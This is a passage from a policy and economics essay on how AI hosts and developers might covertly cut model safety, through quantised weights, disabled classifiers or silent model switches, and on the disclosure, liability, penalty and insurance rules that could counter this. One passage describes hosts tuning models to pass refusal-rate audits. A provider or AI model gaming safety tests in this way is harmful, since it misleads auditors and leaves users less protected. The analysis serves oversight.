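Notices about individual requests have improved since February 2026, when OpenAI's safeguard moved some Codex users to an older model without telling them. According to an OpenAI help page, GPT-5.6 users see a message when a request needs extra safety checks, and they can wait or retry with Luna. OpenAI says that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". When OpenAI blocks a request on cybersecurity grounds on its service for businesses, it returns an error code that the customer's software can record.

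The promise covers only this control, so it doesn't rule out a silent change of model elsewhere. It also doesn't mention effort or precision, and OpenAI can withdraw it by editing the page. But a specific public promise is easier to enforce than a general one, because one user with evidence of a silent switch could show that OpenAI broke it. Publicity can also get a provider to change course quickly, as when Anthropic dropped its covert limits on Claude Fable 5 within days.

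### Cost, unread notices and gaming

Disclosure rules would take the largest share of profit from small hosts. If keeping the log and answering auditors requires one employee who costs $10,000 a month, that is 20% of profit for a host that makes $50,000 a month, but 0.05% for a developer that makes $20 million. Exempting hosts, as the state laws do, avoids this burden but leaves out companies with some of the strongest reasons to trade safety for lower costs. A lighter rule could require hosts to disclose only the model version, the precision and the results of a short refusal test. Software could record the first two automatically, and hosts that run identical configurations could share one laboratory's test results.

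Most customers would never read the disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to 90 online software sellers and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement. A disclosure can still work if a few readers act for many customers. OpenRouter already lets buyers filter hosts by precision, and it could do the same with refusal rates if hosts published them in a standard format. The Illinois bill moves in this direction by requiring risk summaries that software can read. Even experts would struggle to find the important changes in a log with hundreds of trivial entries, so a rule should specify which changes matter.

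Providers may also shift their effort to whatever the rule measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on multitasking predicts. A host that has to publish its refusal rate could tune its model to refuse the test questions, or to refuse more of everything. Kaya's compressed Llama, which refused more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests, would look safer on such a test than it was. Publishing the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests would expose this. To make it harder to tune for the test, an auditor could keep some of the questions secret and change them regularly, as long as its requests looked like ordinary traffic.

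## Which liability rules would counter the incentive?

Disclosure works only if customers punish a provider that cuts safety, and they have little reason to do so when the harm falls on strangers. Liability can make the provider pay for that harm whether or not its customers care.

### An experiment with liability

In 2011, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published an experiment comparing liability with three other remedies for cheating. In it, 936 students traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. The costs and benefits of the treatments were the same as in the market Erlei later studied, where the expensive treatment solves any problem and the cheap one solves only small problems.

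Under liability, sellers had to solve the customer's problem. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the treatment they provided. With reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had met before, and with competition, they could choose among all four sellers. The researchers tested all 16 combinations. The table shows each remedy by itself.

| Remedy | Customers who bought | Share of possible gains achieved | Customers with a big problem who got the cheap treatment |
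|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Ruled out |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |

Only liability ended undertreatment, which the rules of the game guaranteed by preventing liable sellers from undertreating anyone. The measured effects were that customers bought far more often and the market achieved over four times as much of its possible gain. Customers paid for the protection through a rise in the average price from 7.08 to 7.77, but their average earnings still rose from 1.00 to 2.12 per round. Without liability, they would have earned more by staying out of the market, at 1.6 per round.

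Verifiability failed largely because of how sellers set prices. They most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which left profits of 4 and 2 respectively. A seller could openly provide the cheap treatment to someone who needed the expensive one. A cryptographic proof that a particular model ran is also a kind of verifiability. It should help the law firm, which already knows it wants 16-bit weights, more than a ChatGPT user who relies on a router to judge the question.

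### Why harm from AI is hard to trace

Liability in the experiment was perfect, but real liability depends on evidence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a court often can't determine whether a treatment worked, since a patient can hardly prove he is in pain. The result may also depend on what the customer did.

AI adds further difficulties because there is no agreed standard for an adequate refusal rate, and even a sound model sometimes answers a request it should refuse. Suppose a host advertises an open model at 16 bits but serves a 4-bit copy. The original refuses 95% of one kind of dangerous request, and the copy refuses 74%, a drop as large as the one Kadadekar measured in Llama 3.2 3B. Someone in a crisis makes such a request and is injured after following the answer.

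Out of 100 such requests, the copy answers 26. If the original would have answered five of those, there is an 81% chance that compression made the difference, which would satisfy a court that asks whether compression more likely than not caused the injury. But if the copy refuses 90% of the requests, it answers ten, and the original would still have answered five. The chance is then exactly 50%, so the host would win every such case even though compression doubled its rate of dangerous answers.

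Repeated attempts make the cause even less certain. If the person makes ten independent attempts, the original has a 40% chance of answering at least once, and the weaker copy has a 65% chance. The chance that compression mattered then falls to 38%. A phishing victim can't even make this comparison, because he doesn't know which model wrote the email.

### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove that the service was defective and that the defect harmed him. It doesn't matter how careful the host was. Under negligence, he has to prove that the host failed to take reasonable care and that this failure harmed him.

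American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent, a test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A few hundred test requests would have revealed the drop in refusals, so a host that skipped them looks careless. The host could reply that few hosts run such tests, or that its copy of the model passed a standard one. To rebut these defenses, the claimant needs the host's internal records of what it tested and what it knew. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't need those records but still has to find out which copy of the model produced the response.

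Negligence rules work poorly for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. A provider that takes the precautions courts look for pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it gains nothing from precautions that courts can't see. Strict liability gives it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm prevented, including ones that only its own engineers understand. But a careful provider then also pays for failures it could not reasonably have avoided, and it may respond by refusing more harmless requests or withdrawing a useful service.

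### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU is about to apply strict liability to AI services. Its new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The full text, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer.

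A host can also count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product. Where product safety rules set no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and raises the risk. A compressed copy of a model that refuses far fewer requests could meet this test, although under the AI Act's guidelines compression is far too small a change to shift responsibility to the host. A host might argue that those guidelines should also decide whether it counts as a manufacturer.

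Several other provisions fit hidden cuts closely:

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, and courts consider how the seller presented it. A host that sold the copy as the full model has therefore weakened its own defence.
- A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after release if it came from software the manufacturer still controls. This covers a quiet change in precision, and probably a missing classifier.
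- A manufacturer can plead ignorance only if the most advanced accessible knowledge would not have revealed the defect. A host that avoided testing refusals so that it would have no bad news can't use this defence.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the host to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the host fails to comply. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or its causal role was likely. The host can try to rebut these presumptions.

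Compulsory logs would make these powers much more useful, because a host that never recorded which copy answered cannot disclose it. The directive presumes a defect when a product lacks logging that another law requires, but none of the disclosure rules for developers requires a record of the precision, effort and safeguards used for each answer. With such a record, an expert could send the injured person's request to both copies a few hundred times and estimate how often the original would have refused.

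A reversed burden of proof would go further by making the host prove that the original would have given the same answer. The European Parliament and Council deliberately avoided a general reversal. There is a good argument for one here, because the host chose the copy and can rerun the request, while the injured person usually can't. But an honest host with incomplete records might then pay for harm it did not cause. Hosts would also have a reason to keep sensitive conversations for as long as claims remain possible, normally ten years.

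The directive's largest gap is in the kinds of harm it covers. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. They can't claim for financial loss alone. The person in a crisis could therefore sue, but someone who lost his savings to a phishing email could not, and neither could the law firm after a bad summary.

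A separate directive on AI liability, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have filled some of these gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate where Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, raises the related problem of assigning responsibility along a chain of companies. The new directive partly addresses this by letting an injured person claim the full amount from any company liable for the same damage. A reseller can also become liable if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the reseller fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

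### How large a penalty has to be

Compensation by itself deters too little when most cuts go undiscovered. Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* is the classic source for the economic answer, which is to make the penalty larger when discovery is less likely. If a cut saves *D* a month and has a chance *q* of discovery each month, a penalty *F* removes the profit when

*F* ≥ *D*/*q*.

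If a safety cut saves a provider $0.5 million a month and has a 0.1% chance of being discovered each month, deterring it requires a penalty of $500 million. The penalty is this large because a cut so hard to discover would last 1,000 months on average, long enough to save $500 million if the provider survived. Better detection greatly reduces the penalty needed. If an annual audit has a 50% chance of finding the cut, equivalent to about 5.6% a month, a penalty of $9 million is enough.

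The table compares the legal maximums by how likely discovery must be before each one deters a provider from taking that $0.5 million saving. For simplicity, it treats one euro as one dollar.

| Rule | Conduct covered | Maximum | Monthly chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A large developer breaks its duties on safety frameworks, reports or truthful statements | $1 million for a first violation | 50% |
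| EU AI Act | A developer of a general-purpose model breaks its duties under the Act or withholds information from the Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 3.3% at €15 million; 0.17% with a turnover of €10 billion |
| EU product liability | A defective product causes injury or other covered damage | Full compensation, with no cap | Depends on the harm |

The New York maximum could deter a large developer from switching off a classifier to save $10,000 a month if the chance of discovery were at least 1%. It is far too small to deter a cut in precision across a whole service. The European maximum is large enough to matter to the biggest companies, but regulators rarely impose it, and a fine of hundreds of millions for a saving of $0.5 million would look disproportionate. Neither fine applies to a company that only hosts someone else's model, and neither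 law makes a lower refusal rate an offence in itself.

A regulator also has to know how likely a cut was to be discovered. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability in expert services, cites legal scholar Richard Craswell's warning that the simple formula fails when this probability varies from case to case. Suppose two cuts each save $0.5 million, one with a 10% chance of discovery and the other with a 0.1% chance. Deterring them requires penalties of $5 million and $500 million, respectively. A regulator that used the average chance, about 5%, would set the penalty at $10 million. That is twice what the first cut requires but a fiftieth of what the second requires, so the best-hidden cuts would remain the most profitable.

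### Providers that can't pay

A penalty can't take more than the provider owns. Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyses how this weakens the incentive to take care. In the earlier example, switching off a classifier saved $10,000 a month and added a 0.05% monthly chance of a $20 million incident. A provider that can pay in full gains nothing by switching it off, because the expected cost is also $10,000 a month. A host with only $1 million in assets has an expected loss of $500 a month, so it still gains, and a larger fine would not change its decision. The unofficial resellers that closed within months are an extreme case, since a claimant might find nobody left to sue.

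Insurance can provide the money to pay claims. If the law required the host to carry $20 million of cover, an insurer that knew the classifier was off would charge about $10,000 a month more, and the host would have no reason to switch it off. But an insurer that didn't know would charge the same premium either way. The host would then have a stronger incentive to switch the classifier off than it had without insurance, because it would no longer risk even its own $1 million. Compulsory insurance therefore helps only if the insurer can inspect logs or run its own tests, or if the host has to pay a substantial part of each claim. Insurers also generally refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy is more likely to cover a host that failed to test than one that lied.

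Insurance is becoming harder to get. According to Bauer, standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI became available for American business policies in January 2026, and several large insurers have filed to use them or similar wording. Specialist policies typically cover only about $10 million to $25 million per risk. One concern is that a fault in a widely used model could produce claims from many policyholders at once, for example if many hosts had downloaded the same faulty compressed copy.

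### Contracts, disclaimers and warranties

The law firm would have to rely mainly on its contract. Standard terms for online services often offer the service "as is" and limit damages to what the customer recently paid. If the firm pays $50 a month and the limit is a year's fees, it can recover at most $600 for a summary that lost it a client. Some companies make customers bear losses caused even by software that acts on the customer's behalf. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives JPMorgan's AI agent as an example. The new European directive bars contract terms that limit a provider's liability to an injured person, but this doesn't help with purely financial losses.

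A provider can also promise more in its contract than the law requires. A warranty can signal quality because it costs a bad provider more than a good one. If a provider with reliable answers pays out on 1% of its contracts and a poor provider pays out on 10%, the same warranty costs the poor provider ten times as much.

According to Bauer, such a promise can work only if it covers the customer's expected loss and doesn't exceed what the host could pay or a court would enforce. If a bad summary would cost the law firm $10,000 and the firm could prove the failure 80% of the time, the host must promise at least $10,000/0.8 = $12,500. Bauer estimates that American courts enforce agreed damages only up to about the size of the loss, so this promise would be unworkable there. For England, Bauer uses a limit of about three times the loss, and for individually negotiated contracts between German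 businesses, about ten times. The law therefore tends to limit promises on small contracts, while the host's capital limits those on large ones.

Proof becomes harder if the firm checks the work with a model similar to the host's, because the two may share the same blind spots. Bauer writes the chance of proving a failure as

θ = θ₀ × (1 − ξκ),

where θ₀ is the chance with an independent check, κ is the share of errors that models have in common, and ξ is how far the checker depends on the same model. With θ₀ = 0.8, κ = 0.6 and ξ = 0.5, the chance falls to 56% and the host must promise about $17,900.

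Bauer applies this to six kinds of expert work under four legal systems, or 24 cases in all. With ξ at 0.4, warranties could still distinguish good providers from bad ones in 12 cases when ordinary insurance paid, but in only four when policies excluded AI. The exact numbers deserve little weight. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, assumed that firms without insurance could pay 15% of the insured amount. If they could pay 25%, warranties would distinguish providers in ten cases instead of four.

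The argument about shared blind spots applies to work that requires judgement. A warranty that names the weights, the precision and the classifiers is easier to enforce, because an auditor can recompute an answer or inspect a signed record. Setting damages is harder. If the host promised a classifier and didn't run it, the law firm may have lost nothing, in which case a court that ties damages to the customer's loss would award almost nothing. Refunding the price difference is also too weak a remedy, since a provider that gives back its savings only when caught still profits on average. The people the classifier would have protected are not parties to the contract.

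### Deception law and pending bills in the United States

American law bans deceptive business practices even when nobody has been injured. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. A host that advertises 16-bit weights and serves 4-bit ones is an easy case, but a provider that never mentioned its precision or safeguards is much harder to pursue. The law can therefore reward vague marketing, just as disclosure rules reward vague safety frameworks.

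Penalties differ between federal and state law. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court removed the FTC's main shortcut for recovering customers' money in court, and a first offence under the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices usually leads to an order instead of a fine. Many states also let customers sue, in some cases for three times their loss. If the customers' loss equals the provider's saving, triple damages deter a cut in safety only when the chance of being caught is at least one in three. Class actions make these suits affordable when each subscriber has lost only a few dollars.

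Congress is considering several broader rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill might cover a provider whose missing safeguard let an agent break into another company, but apparently not one whose chatbot gave dangerous advice. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House on this issue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has also circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

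Another group of senators has discussed a "duty of care". In the version described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would put part of the burden of proof on the company that has the server logs, before anyone is hurt. It would catch hidden cuts only if the required proof covered the service as it currently runs, including compressed copies of the model and the classifiers. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also override state AI laws. If that included Illinois's annual audit requirement, it would remove one of the few legal checks likely to discover a missing safeguard.
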